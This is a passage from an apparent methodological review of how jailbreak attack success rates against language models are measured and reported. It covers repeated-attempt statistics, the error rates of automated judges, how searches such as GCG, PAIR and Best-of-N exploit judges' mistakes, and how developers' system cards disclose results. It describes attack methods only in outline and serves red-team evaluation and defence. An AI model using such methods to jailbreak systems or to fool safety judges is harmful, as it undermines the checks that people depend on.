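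Success on a single attempt is the right measure for a user who asks once. Someone who wants to pass a prompt on to others needs it to work reliably, and a prompt with a 90% chance of success on each attempt works ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

### When attempts depend on one another

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^K treats every attempt as a fresh draw with the same chance. In a search, each attempt depends on earlier ones. If h_k is the chance that attempt k succeeds given that all earlier attempts failed, then

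P(success within K attempts) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_K).

h_k can rise if a search learns from its failures, and it drops towards zero if the search stalls. Suppose a search has a 5% chance of success at each of its first ten attempts and then gets stuck. Its overall chance of success is 40%, whether it stops at ten attempts or at 100. A tester who observed the first ten and applied the formula for independent attempts would predict 99% for 100 attempts. Biroli states that the trap model doesn't cover GCG, PAIR or other iterative attacks for this reason, and SABER has the same limit.

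Even repeated sampling can break the assumption if several attempts share a prompt. Suppose half of all altered versions of a request have a 20% chance of success per response and the other half never succeed. Ten responses to ten different versions will include at least one success 65% of the time. For ten responses to a single version, the figure is only 45%, because half of the time the tester has picked a version that never works.

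The formula does apply to complete runs of a search that start independently, as cold restarts do. Nguyen and colleagues' experiments allow a rough check. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 16% of requests to Vicuna-7B with one chain of up to five rewrites, and on 64% with five chains. Five independent chains with a 16% chance each would succeed on 58%, which is close to the observed 64% given that the test used 50 requests.

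The same change of settings reversed the ranking of two attacks. When the rewriting attack had five chains and the science-fiction template had one response, the rewriting attack won by 64% to 32%. When the rewriting attack had one chain and the template had five responses, the template won by 66% to 16%. In the second comparison, both attacks had at most five responses from the target, but the template's five were sampled separately, while each of the rewriting attack's prompts built on the one before.

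Beyer and colleagues describe both kinds of attack by listing how many responses the attacker samples at each step. The list is 1, 1, …, 1 for Best-of-N and 0, 0, …, 0, 1 for GCG. GCG's one response accounts for less than 0.01% of its computation at the usual settings, so sampling 100 responses from the final suffix would add less than 1%. These responses are independent draws once the suffix is fixed, so a tester can use the formula for them, but not for the 500 steps that produced the suffix. In the paper's experiments, adding repeated sampling to existing attacks raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points for the same computation.

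## Can the judge be trusted when a search optimises against it?

Repeated attempts can turn a judge's small error rate into a large one. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, independently each time. Over 100 harmless responses to one behaviour, it has an 87% chance of recording at least one false success. The problem is worse when a search uses the judge's score to choose its next candidate, because the search keeps any candidate that scores well, including those the judge scored wrongly.

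### Kinds of judge and their usual errors

The simplest judges look for set phrases. Some count a response as a success unless it contains a refusal phrase, and others count it if it contains a compliant phrase. A trained classifier, such as the one released with *HarmBench*, is a language model fine-tuned on labelled responses. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that follows written instructions. Some prompted judges give a single overall verdict, while StrongREJECT first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. Researchers usually compare judges against human labels, although people are slow and don't always agree.

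Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, collected failed attacks of five kinds and measured how often each judge counted them as successes:

| Judge | Agrees, then refuses | Gives only general advice | Rewords the request | Garbled text | Misreads the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 8% | 36% | 88% | 74% | 73% |
| Compliant phrase | 85% | 62% | 34% | 45% | 66% |
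| *HarmBench* classifier | 31% | 13% | 64% | 36% | 22% |
| PAIR's prompted judge | 17% | 10% | 17% | 15% | 12% |
| StrongREJECT | 22% | 25% | 17% | 11% | 39% |
| GuidedEval | 6% | 9% | 5% | 4% | 7% |

A language model sorted the responses into these five kinds. A few responses did contain some harmful information, so some of the "mistakes" in the table are correct verdicts. The phrase-matching judges still do far worse than the best of the others. This helps explain why T-GCG's success rate fell from 73.6% to about 40% when GPT-4o replaced a check for refusal phrases as the judge.

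GuidedEval, in the last row, is Huang and colleagues' own method. For each of 200 harmful requests, they listed the specific things and steps a useful answer must contain, an average of 4.3 per request. The judge only has to check whether each item is present, and the score is the share it finds. Two human experts agreed with each other on 93% of 700 responses and with the models' verdicts on 89% to 97%.

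The best attack averaged about 30% under GuidedEval, although some had been reported to exceed 90% on other test sets. These figures aren't directly comparable. GuidedEval gives partial credit, so 30% could mean that three responses in ten were complete or that every response was 30% complete. The ranking of attacks is more informative. For black-box attacks, the check for refusal phrases almost reversed GuidedEval's order, while the language-model judges broadly agreed with it.

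GuidedEval also reduced the variance in scores between judge models by at least 76% compared with the other methods. Part of this reduction may be arithmetic, since a disagreement about one item on a list changes the score less than a disagreement about a yes-or-no verdict.

### How errors change the measured rate

Let α be the true rate, meaning the share of cases that are really successes (not the beta-distribution parameter of the same name). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it flags by mistake. The expected measured rate is

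expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. One set has 330 non-refusal responses from GPT-4o mini, of which humans labelled 73 as successes. The prompted judge from *JailbreakBench* was right on 85.5% of this set, but a judge that always answered "failure" would have been right on 78%. Mu's other figures imply that the *JailbreakBench* judge caught 55 of the 73 successes (a true positive rate of 75%) and wrongly flagged 30 of the 257 failures (a false positive rate of 12%).

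The measured rate is therefore 85 out of 330, or 26%, fairly close to the true rate of 22%. The 18 successes the judge missed cancelled more than half of the 30 it wrongly added. This cancellation depends on the true rate. If only 1% of the responses had been harmful, the rate measured by the same judge would have been about 12%, and nearly all the successes it counted would have been false.

The most accurate of the six judges, JADES, divides each request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately. Its false positive rate on this set was 3.9%. JADES also did best on the other set, but its developers built that set.

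A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. The tester estimates TPR and FPR from a sample labelled by people. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the two rates are close together. With a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45%, for example, a measured rate of 50% implies a true rate of 50%, but a measured rate of 52% implies 70%.

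### How a search multiplies mistakes

For independent mistakes, the formula for repeated attempts gives these chances of at least one false success among harmless responses:

| Mistakes per harmless response | 1 response | 10 responses | 100 responses | 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |

When the attack success rate counts behaviours with at least one success, the formula should use the chance of at least one false positive per behaviour, which is higher than the FPR for a single response. Suppose an attack really works on 30% of behaviours and the judge never misses a real success. With 100 responses per behaviour and a 2% FPR per response, the expected measured rate is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.87, or 91%.

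A judge's mistakes aren't fully independent. If the 2% comes from a judge that is always wrong about one behaviour in 50 and never wrong about the rest, 100 responses per behaviour produce no more false successes than one. Most judges probably fall between this extreme and full independence.

Restarts and mutation make the judge's mistakes more independent. A stalled GCG run keeps producing similar suffixes, which tend to draw similar responses, so a judge that correctly rejects one will probably reject the others. Ten restarts produce ten responses that differ more from each other. If the tester judges all ten, the chance of a false success rises from 2% to as much as 18%. It stays at 2% if the tester picks the run with the lowest loss and judges only that one. Some of the apparent gain from restarting or mutating a stalled search may therefore be false successes that come from judging more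 varied responses.

A search guided by a judge also selects for the judge's mistakes. Suppose a search produces 1,000 responses to one behaviour, and ten of them are harmful. A judge that catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones will flag eight of the ten and about 20 of the other 990. If the search returns one of the flagged responses at random, that response will be harmless about 71% of the time.

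A genetic search also breeds new candidates from the flagged ones. If the 20 false successes share some feature that misleads the judge, such as an eager tone, their descendants will tend to have it too. The judge's error rate then rises during the search, so an estimate based on ordinary responses will be too low. GCG is less exposed to this because its loss doesn't involve a judge.

### Human labels on apparent successes

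*A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026, tested judges on the kind of response that a search returns. The study ran five attacks on 100 *HarmBench* behaviours, against four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A version of StrongREJECT picked out the apparent successes, and people rated 6,642 of them from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Responses rated 3 or higher counted as harmful, including partial answers and instructions that wouldn't work in practice.

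Even by this lenient standard, only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper prints 78% next to this count, but the percentages for the two groups are the wrong way round.)

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption. It varied with three things:

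- **The attack.** One measure of a judge is how often it scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one, where 50% is guesswork. On Llama-3.1-8B, a judge called JailJudge managed 64% for responses to GCG but 48% for GCG-REINFORCE, the version by Geisler and colleagues that uses a judge's score during the search.
- **The target model.** On responses to unaltered requests, the *HarmBench* classifier's accuracy was 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters.
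- **The behaviour.** Keeping only the 41 behaviours that were easiest to judge raised the average accuracy to 70%.

We would expect a low figure like the one for GCG-REINFORCE if the search had exploited judges' errors, but this figure comes from one judge and one target model.

These accuracies are much lower than Mu's, even for the same judge. The *HarmBench* classifier was right on 88.3% of Mu's other set, which includes plain refusals. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, StrongREJECT had already removed most of the easy cases. The results therefore show that a second judge may be of little help in checking the successes a first one has flagged, but not that judges are near chance on all responses.

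Adding more judges wouldn't necessarily solve this, because judges make many of the same mistakes. For at least three of the four judges, accuracy fell to 30% or less on responses that the other three had all misjudged. If their errors had been independent, it would have stayed above 50%.

Correcting for the judge's mistakes also changed the ranking of attacks. The correction multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. On the smallest Gemma model, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest afterwards.

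This correction probably lowers Best-of-N's success rate too much, because Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per behaviour and could have several flagged responses for each. If 22% of flagged responses are harmful and they are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one in ten is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

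That advice works less well on the hardest behaviours. Biroli scored four million Best-of-N responses from a small Qwen model with two classifiers, Granite Guardian and the one from *HarmBench*, and checked 500 of the responses by hand. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of all responses and the *HarmBench* classifier flagged 0.3%. An estimated 14% of the responses Granite Guardian flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the *HarmBench* classifier.

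On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 responses that Granite Guardian alone had flagged were harmful. It wrongly flagged about 1.4% of all responses to these requests. At that rate, 100 responses have a 76% chance of including at least one false success. Since the success rate at large budgets depends mainly on the hardest requests, it can reflect the judge's errors more than the model's vulnerability.

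### Swapping the judge

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, kept the responses fixed and changed only the judge. They used Garak, an open-source program that runs standard attacks on a model and reports a success rate for each type of attack. They collected about 23,000 responses from three models and scored them with both Garak's built-in judges, most of which match words or patterns, and a prompted judge, Grok-4.1.

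The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses for 22 of the 25 attack types. That threshold is low, since two good judges could easily disagree on 5% of responses. More worryingly, the verdicts differed on over half of the responses for six types, and on 97% for one of those six.

To find out which judge was right, Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a reference. On the 22 unstable types, Grok-4.1 matched GPT-5.2 89% of the time, while the built-in judges matched it 72% of the time. Because GPT-5.2 is also a language model, it may share some of Grok-4.1's mistakes, which would inflate their agreement. GPT-5.2 agreed with one of the researchers on 93% of 200 responses, and in 10 of the 14 disagreements it recorded a success where the researcher did not.

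The built-in judges were more accurate than the newer kind for four of the 22 types. Replacing 17 of the built-in judges gave slightly higher overall accuracy (89.9%) than replacing all of them (89.3%). A majority vote of three prompted judges was 88.1% accurate, no better than Grok-4.1 alone.

Using a newer judge doesn't guarantee a reliable success rate either. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a test set of multi-turn conversations, the success rates from two recent judges differed by about 30% on two of the target models.

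A comparison can still be valid with errors this large if they affect both sides equally. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) compared four versions of an image-based attack, and a person labelled 250 of the responses, agreeing with the judge on only 80% of them. Replacing the judge's labels with the human ones would have changed the four success rates by 7 points or less and left the paper's main orderings the same. The sample deliberately included many borderline responses, so 80% probably understates the judge's overall accuracy.

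### Harmful answers that judges miss

A judge can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Huang and colleagues found that prompts from PAIR often draw answers with safety disclaimers or an educational tone, which cause some judges to miss the harmful content. DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, produces so much irrelevant text that judges can miss the harmful part.

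In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models from four companies using a strict judge. It counts a response as a success only if it passes three checks, for compliance, relevance and specific harmful content. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, the judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes overall and 33% of those in biology. If the true success rate were 50%, the measured rate would be 39%.

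These misses matter because Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as "universal" only if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in some area of harm. If the judge missed 33% of successes for every biology jailbreak, even one that always worked would have a recorded success rate of 67% and would not count. The judge recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks against one model, Grok 4.3, so the misses can't be spread this evenly. They may still have pushed some weaker jailbreaks below the threshold.

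The share of misses could also be higher than 23.6%. Most of the labelled sample was split evenly between flagged and unflagged responses, but unflagged responses are usually far more common in testing. Every miss is an unflagged response, so a sample with too few unflagged responses will contain too few misses.

In Biroli's audit, three of 96 responses that both classifiers had passed as safe were harmful. Both classifiers had passed 3.8 million responses in total, so at that rate they would have missed about 120,000 harmful ones. About 29,000 of the responses that at least one classifier flagged were harmful. An estimate based on three harmful responses is very rough, but even the lower end of Biroli's interval, 1%, would mean that the classifiers missed more harmful responses than they caught.

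On these figures, about 3.7% of the four million responses were harmful. Granite Guardian flagged a similar share, 4.4%, but about 86% of the responses it flagged were harmless. A plausible overall rate is therefore not evidence that a judge is flagging the right responses.

### Repeated verdicts, new responses and human checks

One remedy is to run the judge more than once. Monteuuis and colleagues found that requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points but did not change the order of the attacks. PAIR fell from 96% to 80% but stayed ahead of TAP, followed by Best-of-N. This is weak evidence about the order, because the study used only ten test prompts and ran each attack five times. An appendix calculates confidence intervals as if there had been 1,000 prompts, although *JailbreakBench*, the source of the prompts, contains only 100 behaviours. With ten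 prompts, the intervals would be about ten times as wide.

The paper also contradicts itself about the effect of the judge's temperature. According to the introduction, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the success rate from a single verdict by up to 54 points. In the results section, the rate instead falls by 15 to 54 points. The largest fall was for the Crescendo attack, from 86% to 32% when it had to pass ten checks. The paper has only charts, with no tables of results that would settle the question.

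A simple calculation supports the second version for repeated checks. Suppose the judge, at temperature 1, has a 60% chance of calling a response harmful, which counts as a pass. At temperature 0 the judge always gives the likelier verdict, so the response passes ten checks out of ten. At temperature 1 it passes all ten only 0.6% of the time. For a single check, temperature 1 could raise or lower the chance of passing, because a response with a 40% chance of a harmful verdict never passes at temperature 0 but passes 40% of the time at temperature 1.

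Judging each response repeatedly removes only random mistakes. If an eager tone always fools the judge, it will be wrong all ten times, so the ranking of attacks could hold up under this test and still change when people check the responses. Requiring ten positive verdicts in a row also rejects some real successes, because a harmful response that the judge flags 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of passing.

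After the search ends, a tester can also draw new responses to the final prompt and judge only those. The search may have kept the original response because the judge wrongly called it harmful. If such mistakes are independent and occur 2% of the time, a prompt that succeeded through one of them will fool the judge again on only 2% of new responses. Judging new responses measures how reliably the final prompt works, not whether the search ever drew a harmful response.

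Generating new responses from the same prompt doesn't help if they consistently mislead the judge. The tester then needs a second judge for the final score, preferably of a different kind, so that the search has not selected for that judge's mistakes. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges share many weaknesses, so people should also check a sample of the final judge's verdicts.

*Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests attacks on software agents, combines several of these precautions. It uses one judge to build the test set and another for the final results, and people checked samples of both judges' verdicts. The checkers agreed with the first judge on 94% of the sample and with the second on 98%, and every error they found was a failed attack that the judge had counted as a success. Attacks on agents are easier to judge, because the checkers could see whether each attack had its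 intended effect.

A human check needs to cover the responses that the judge rejected as well as those it accepted, because any successful jailbreaks the judge missed will be among the rejected ones. It should also cover each attack and target model separately. If the tester applies the same false positive and false negative rates to every attack, the corrected success rates will favour the attacks that fool the judge most often.

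Developers can optimise against a judge too, by training a model until the judge passes its responses. Partly for this reason, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which an industry consortium published in October, keeps its judge's component models, instructions and thresholds private, though authorised reviewers can inspect them. The consortium also withheld each model's results for individual categories of harm, because the judge's error rate was still above target and the consortium couldn't yet include that error in the published margins of error.

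## How should an attack success rate be measured and reported?

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on the same 100 *HarmBench* behaviours and the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in six slightly different set-ups. A careful researcher might have chosen any of the six, yet the attack success rate ranged from 47% to 85%. Readers need to know the set-up to reproduce a rate or compare it with another.

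### Details that change the rate

The reference set-up used the chat template that Meta recommends (the markers that separate the user's text from the model's), a system message, 16-bit weights and a strict filter on the tokens the search could use. Each of the other set-ups changed one thing:

| Change from the reference set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Default template from a common software library | 85% |
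| Looser token filter from a standard GCG program | 78% |
| Non-English characters and symbols allowed | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

With only 100 behaviours, the gaps of one to eight points could largely be due to chance, but the 30-point drop without a system message could not. When the switch to 8-bit weights was the only change, the rate fell by six points. Beyer and colleagues put the effect at 14 points, but they compared the 8-bit run with the 85% run, which also used a different template.

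Omitting one space token from the target opening lowered GCG's success rate on Llama-2 from 91% to 63% of behaviours after 250 steps. Llama-2 begins every response with this special token, but the usual software doesn't add it to the target opening. If the tester doesn't add it either, the search has to steer the model away from a token it is very likely to produce. Testers can easily miss this mistake because the program gives no error message and drops the space when it displays the response.

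Some search programs also return suffixes whose tokens a user could not reproduce by typing. When a user submits the text, the tokenizer may merge the end of the request and the start of the suffix into one token, so the model does not receive the tokens that the search chose. Beyer and colleagues recommend storing every candidate as text that a user could type.

### A procedure

Stalled searches, unequal budgets and unreliable judges call for precautions of their own. A tester can combine them as follows:

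1. State what the attacker can see and change, and define the estimand.
2. Record the model version, chat template, system message, numerical precision and generation settings.
3. Fix the budget for each behaviour, in both target calls and computing operations.
4. Tune the attack and the baseline with the same number of trials, on behaviours outside the test set. Add a control with no optimisation.
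5. Run several seeds. For each run, log the best loss, the step at which it last improved, the calls used and the reason the run stopped.
6. Draw fresh responses to the final prompts and have a separate judge score them.
7. Rerun the failures with new seeds and report the result separately.
8. Calculate intervals that treat the behaviour as the unit and keep both attacks' results on it together.

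Beyer and colleagues recommend several of these steps. They also recommend that each new test set come with a small, fixed development set for quick experiments, and that headline results use the full set. Anyone who trains a defence should train it on different behaviours from those in the test, and should report how often the defended model refuses harmless requests.

Researchers advise using more than one common judge and checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. They compared two judges, the *HarmBench* classifier and StrongREJECT, on 5.3 million responses from 25 models. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks and up to 24 for some models.

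Few papers report confidence intervals, although the test sets are small. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 behaviours, the 95% interval runs from 42% to 58%. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. An automated judge scored o1 as safe on 87.5% of the prompts and Claude on 78.9%, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.004). Human labels gave 92% and 90%, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.38). An interval shows how much the choice of prompts matters, but it can't correct for a judge that is stricter with one model than with the other.

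### Changing one part at a time

Attack papers often change the search, the loss and the prompt template together, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) provides open-source software that separates an attack into four parts: the target model, the loss, the search algorithm and the text around the suffix. The software handles templates, batching and gradients the same way for every search, so a tester can replace one part and leave the other three unchanged. It includes 17 search algorithms and 16 losses.

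Ben-Tov and Sharif checked their version of GCG against a widely used one on 45 matched runs. The average final losses were close (0.60 and 0.63), and theirs was lower in 25 runs. Both versions ran the same algorithm for 500 steps, but theirs took about 60 minutes per run and the other took 149. Running time is therefore a poor unit for a budget when two attacks use different software.

They then ranked 14 searches by the loss each reached with the same number of computing operations, on 15 harmful requests, four models and three seeds. GCG's average rank was about 4.5. PAL, a variant that tests 128 candidates per step instead of 512, came first, averaging about 3. RAL, which replaces PAL's gradient with random numbers and tests 32 candidates per step, averaged about 5. The gradient seems to help, since PAL beat RAL, but a search without one can roughly match GCG by using the same amount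 of computation differently.

Ben-Tov and Sharif call PAL's lead over GCG significant because it just exceeds their threshold of 1.48 ranks. They calculated that threshold as if they had 180 independent tasks, but each request appears with three seeds on every model. If the three seeds always gave the same result, there would be only 60 independent tasks and the threshold would be about 2.6, which is larger than PAL's lead. They also used mostly published settings rather than tuning each search equally, so better settings might change the ranking.

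Their controls show why a test needs a version with no optimisation. On Gemma-3-12B, a suffix of repeated punctuation marks had an average jailbreak score of 2% on its own and 72% inside the hand-written template of Andriushchenko and colleagues. Optimising the suffix for one request at a time raised the 72% by at most about six percentage points. A paper that reported only the final score could therefore attribute the template's effect to the search.

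### From raw logs to a usable statement

Suppose a tester has the weights of a chat model with 7 billion parameters and a random sample of 200 behaviours from a larger collection. For each behaviour, the attack runs three independent GCG searches of 500 steps, and the baseline runs one search of 1,500 steps. Both methods therefore have the same total number of steps, and both sample a response every ten steps, so each uses at most 150 target calls and about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per behaviour. A run stops early if the search's own judge accepts a response. The tester has tuned both methods equally on 40 other behaviours.

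The logs of the attack's 600 runs show how often the judge accepted a response:

| Runs accepted, out of three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | 80 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The judge accepted 30 + 60 + 180 = 270 runs, or 45%, which is the figure a careless report would give. The same logs also support 60% (at least one accepted run) or 30% (all three accepted). The other 330 runs reached the step limit. In 210 of them, the best loss had not improved for 200 steps, which suggests that many had stalled.

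The 45% average over runs should be reported with a confidence interval. Treating the 600 runs as independent gives a 95% interval of 41% to 49%, but this is too narrow because the three runs on each behaviour tend to succeed or fail together. The tester should instead use a bootstrap that keeps those runs together. It draws 200 behaviours at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and calculates the success rate from all three runs of each. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the calculated rates gives the interval, which here is about 39% to 51%.

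However, the tester had chosen a different estimand, the probability that the attack's final prompt draws a harmful answer when sent once. For each of the 120 behaviours with an accepted run, the final prompt is the accepted one with the lowest loss. For the other 80, it is the one with the lowest loss overall. The model writes one new response to each prompt, and two people label all 200 without knowing which prompts the judge had accepted. They find 80 harmful responses in the first group and 4 in the second, so the attack's success rate is 84 out of 200, or 42%, with a binomial interval of 35% to 49%.

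The baseline, labelled in the same way, succeeds on 66 behaviours (33%). The two attacks overlap as follows:

| | Baseline succeeds | Baseline fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack succeeds** | 58 | 26 |
| **Attack fails** | 8 | 108 |

The attack leads by 9 points. If the tester treated the two sets of results as separate samples, the interval for this lead would run from −0.4 to 18 points, which includes no difference at all. But both attacks faced the same behaviours, and only the 34 on which they disagreed can separate them. With b = 26, c = 8 and n = 200, the standard error of the paired difference is

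√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(34 − 1.62) / 200 ≈ 2.8 points,

and the interval runs from about 3 to 15 points.

Each behaviour had its own searches, so these intervals also reflect random variation between searches. If all 200 behaviours shared one suffix, the intervals would not include this variation, because one lucky or unlucky seed would affect every result. The tester would then need several complete runs to measure it.

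Finally, the tester runs two more searches on each of the 116 behaviours that failed, and 14 of the new prompts draw a harmful response. At least 98 of the 200 behaviours, or 49%, are therefore breakable. This figure needs its own line because it took up to five searches and a second fresh response. The unaltered requests, sent once each, succeed on four behaviours. The bare "45%" becomes:

> With access to the weights, we ran three 500-step suffix searches per behaviour (at most 150 target calls and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations). The resulting prompts produced a harmful answer on one fresh try for 84 of 200 behaviours, or 42% (95% interval 35–49%). One 1,500-step search with the same budget reached 33%, a paired difference of 9 points (3–15). The unaltered requests reached 2%. We ran two more searches on each behaviour where the first three had failed, and these succeeded for 14 more, so at least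 49% of the behaviours can be elicited. Two people labelled every final response. We list the model version, template, system message, precision and generation settings with the logs.

### What developers and outside testers disclose

Several recent system cards, the documents developers publish with each major model to describe its tests and safeguards, report how attack success changes with the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) shows that attacks that adapted to the model succeeded against it as a coding agent 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If all the scenarios had been equally easy, the rate with 100 attempts would have been about 99%, so some were much harder than others.

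A single attack success rate is hard to interpret when it is unclear whether it counts scenarios or attempts. According to Digital Applied (2026), the June 2026 card for Anthropic's Fable 5 gives a rate of 0.41% for adaptive prompt injection in coding, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts, the model resisted attack in almost every scenario. If it is the chance that each attempt succeeds, and that chance is the same in every scenario, 56% of scenarios would be broken within 200 attempts.

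OpenAI's cards also separate kinds of attack. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) has one section for static jailbreaks and another for attacks over several turns of conversation. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 7, 2026), on the next two models, also covers these multi-turn attacks. Bao Yilong of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports that both models resisted multi-turn attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every attack budget tested.

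The choice of test prompts can change an attack success rate as much as the attack budget can. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into its test requests and removed examples on which all its models, including older ones, were consistently safe. Removing those examples makes differences between models easier to see, but it also raises the failure rate. For example, ten failures are about 3% of 300 examples but 10% of the 100 that might remain after filtering. OpenAI also disclosed that its automated grader had caused some of the errors.

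Test results can depend heavily on which safeguards are active. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where a system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. But in Beyer and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1, adding a system message raised the attack's success rate. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of the model without the separate biological classifiers rarely refused requests to help evade screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an update that refused every request on the task. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

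Reports also need to define success in advance. Shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, but Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This doesn't rule out less severe ones, so readers need to know what counts as critical.

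The choice of comparison also affects the headline result. Anthropic said that Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's card, had the best result yet on an outside test of prompt injection and scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, objected that the card played down a decline in resistance to prompt injection. Both descriptions can be accurate if they refer to different tests or different earlier models. In November 2026, OpenAI was more direct about GPT-6.2, stating in a summary quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it had adjusted the models' refusals after jailbreak resistance had worsened.

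The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, an outside tester, attacked Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests. With that many requests, sampling error is at most about one percentage point, and the judging rule matters more. The June 2026 version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* counted an attack as a success if a majority of three judges agreed. Another version, which adds Fable 5.1, required four of five. Suppose each judge independently flags 80% of real successes and 10% of failures. A majority of three then accepts 90% of real successes and 3% of failures, while four of five accept 74% and 0.05%. Both panels reviewed only the attacks that a first check had marked as successes, so neither could recover any successes that check had missed.

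Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a simulated company network. The test measured hacking ability, not resistance to jailbreaks, but a jailbreak test needs to report the same kinds of details. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes at an estimated $50. Its cyber safeguards were off, and a set-up error gave it a head start. With only 12 attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence.

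When people repeat figures from such tests, they may leave out the test conditions. Penligent, a security site, warned readers that the institute's earlier work on GPT-5.6 did not show an "83 percent jailbreak rate" for the version the public uses.

### Cost and secrecy

A thorough evaluation takes a lot of computing time. Ben-Tov and Sharif measured a speed of about an hour per 500 steps on a 12-billion-parameter model. At that speed, the invented evaluation would take up to 1,400 hours on one processor, or about two months. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that larger test sets would shut out some academic groups, and that a small set is enough when the effect is large. With 50 behaviours instead of 200, the interval for the 9-point lead would run from about −2 to 20 points, but a 35-point lead would still be clear. A group with little computing power can therefore test fewer behaviours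 and limit itself to claims about large effects. Recording seeds, settings and stopping reasons adds almost no work at any scale.

Beyer and colleagues also consider the objection that machine learning has advanced despite flawed measurements. The objection is somewhat persuasive for research on attacks, where a poor test may still identify the better of two methods. It is less persuasive for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because that decision depends on the size of the risk as well as the ranking.

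Publishing everything could also help attackers. Ben-Tov and Sharif accept that their software makes attacks easier, and they told the affected companies about it before release. They argue that its methods were already public and that an attacker can manage with a rough copy, while researchers who test defences need a faithful one. This argument is strongest for old algorithms and doesn't justify publishing new prompts that work against a model people are using.

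Testers can give readers most of the information they need to interpret an attack success rate without publishing working prompts. They can publish the budget, the number of attempts, the judge's error rates and the result for each numbered behaviour, and send the prompts and responses only to the developer and to reviewers who agree to keep them private. They may still need to withhold some other details, such as which kind of attack works best on a particular product, until the developer has made a fix. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30, received updated configurations on November 6 and published its account on December 2, about two weeks after the model's release.
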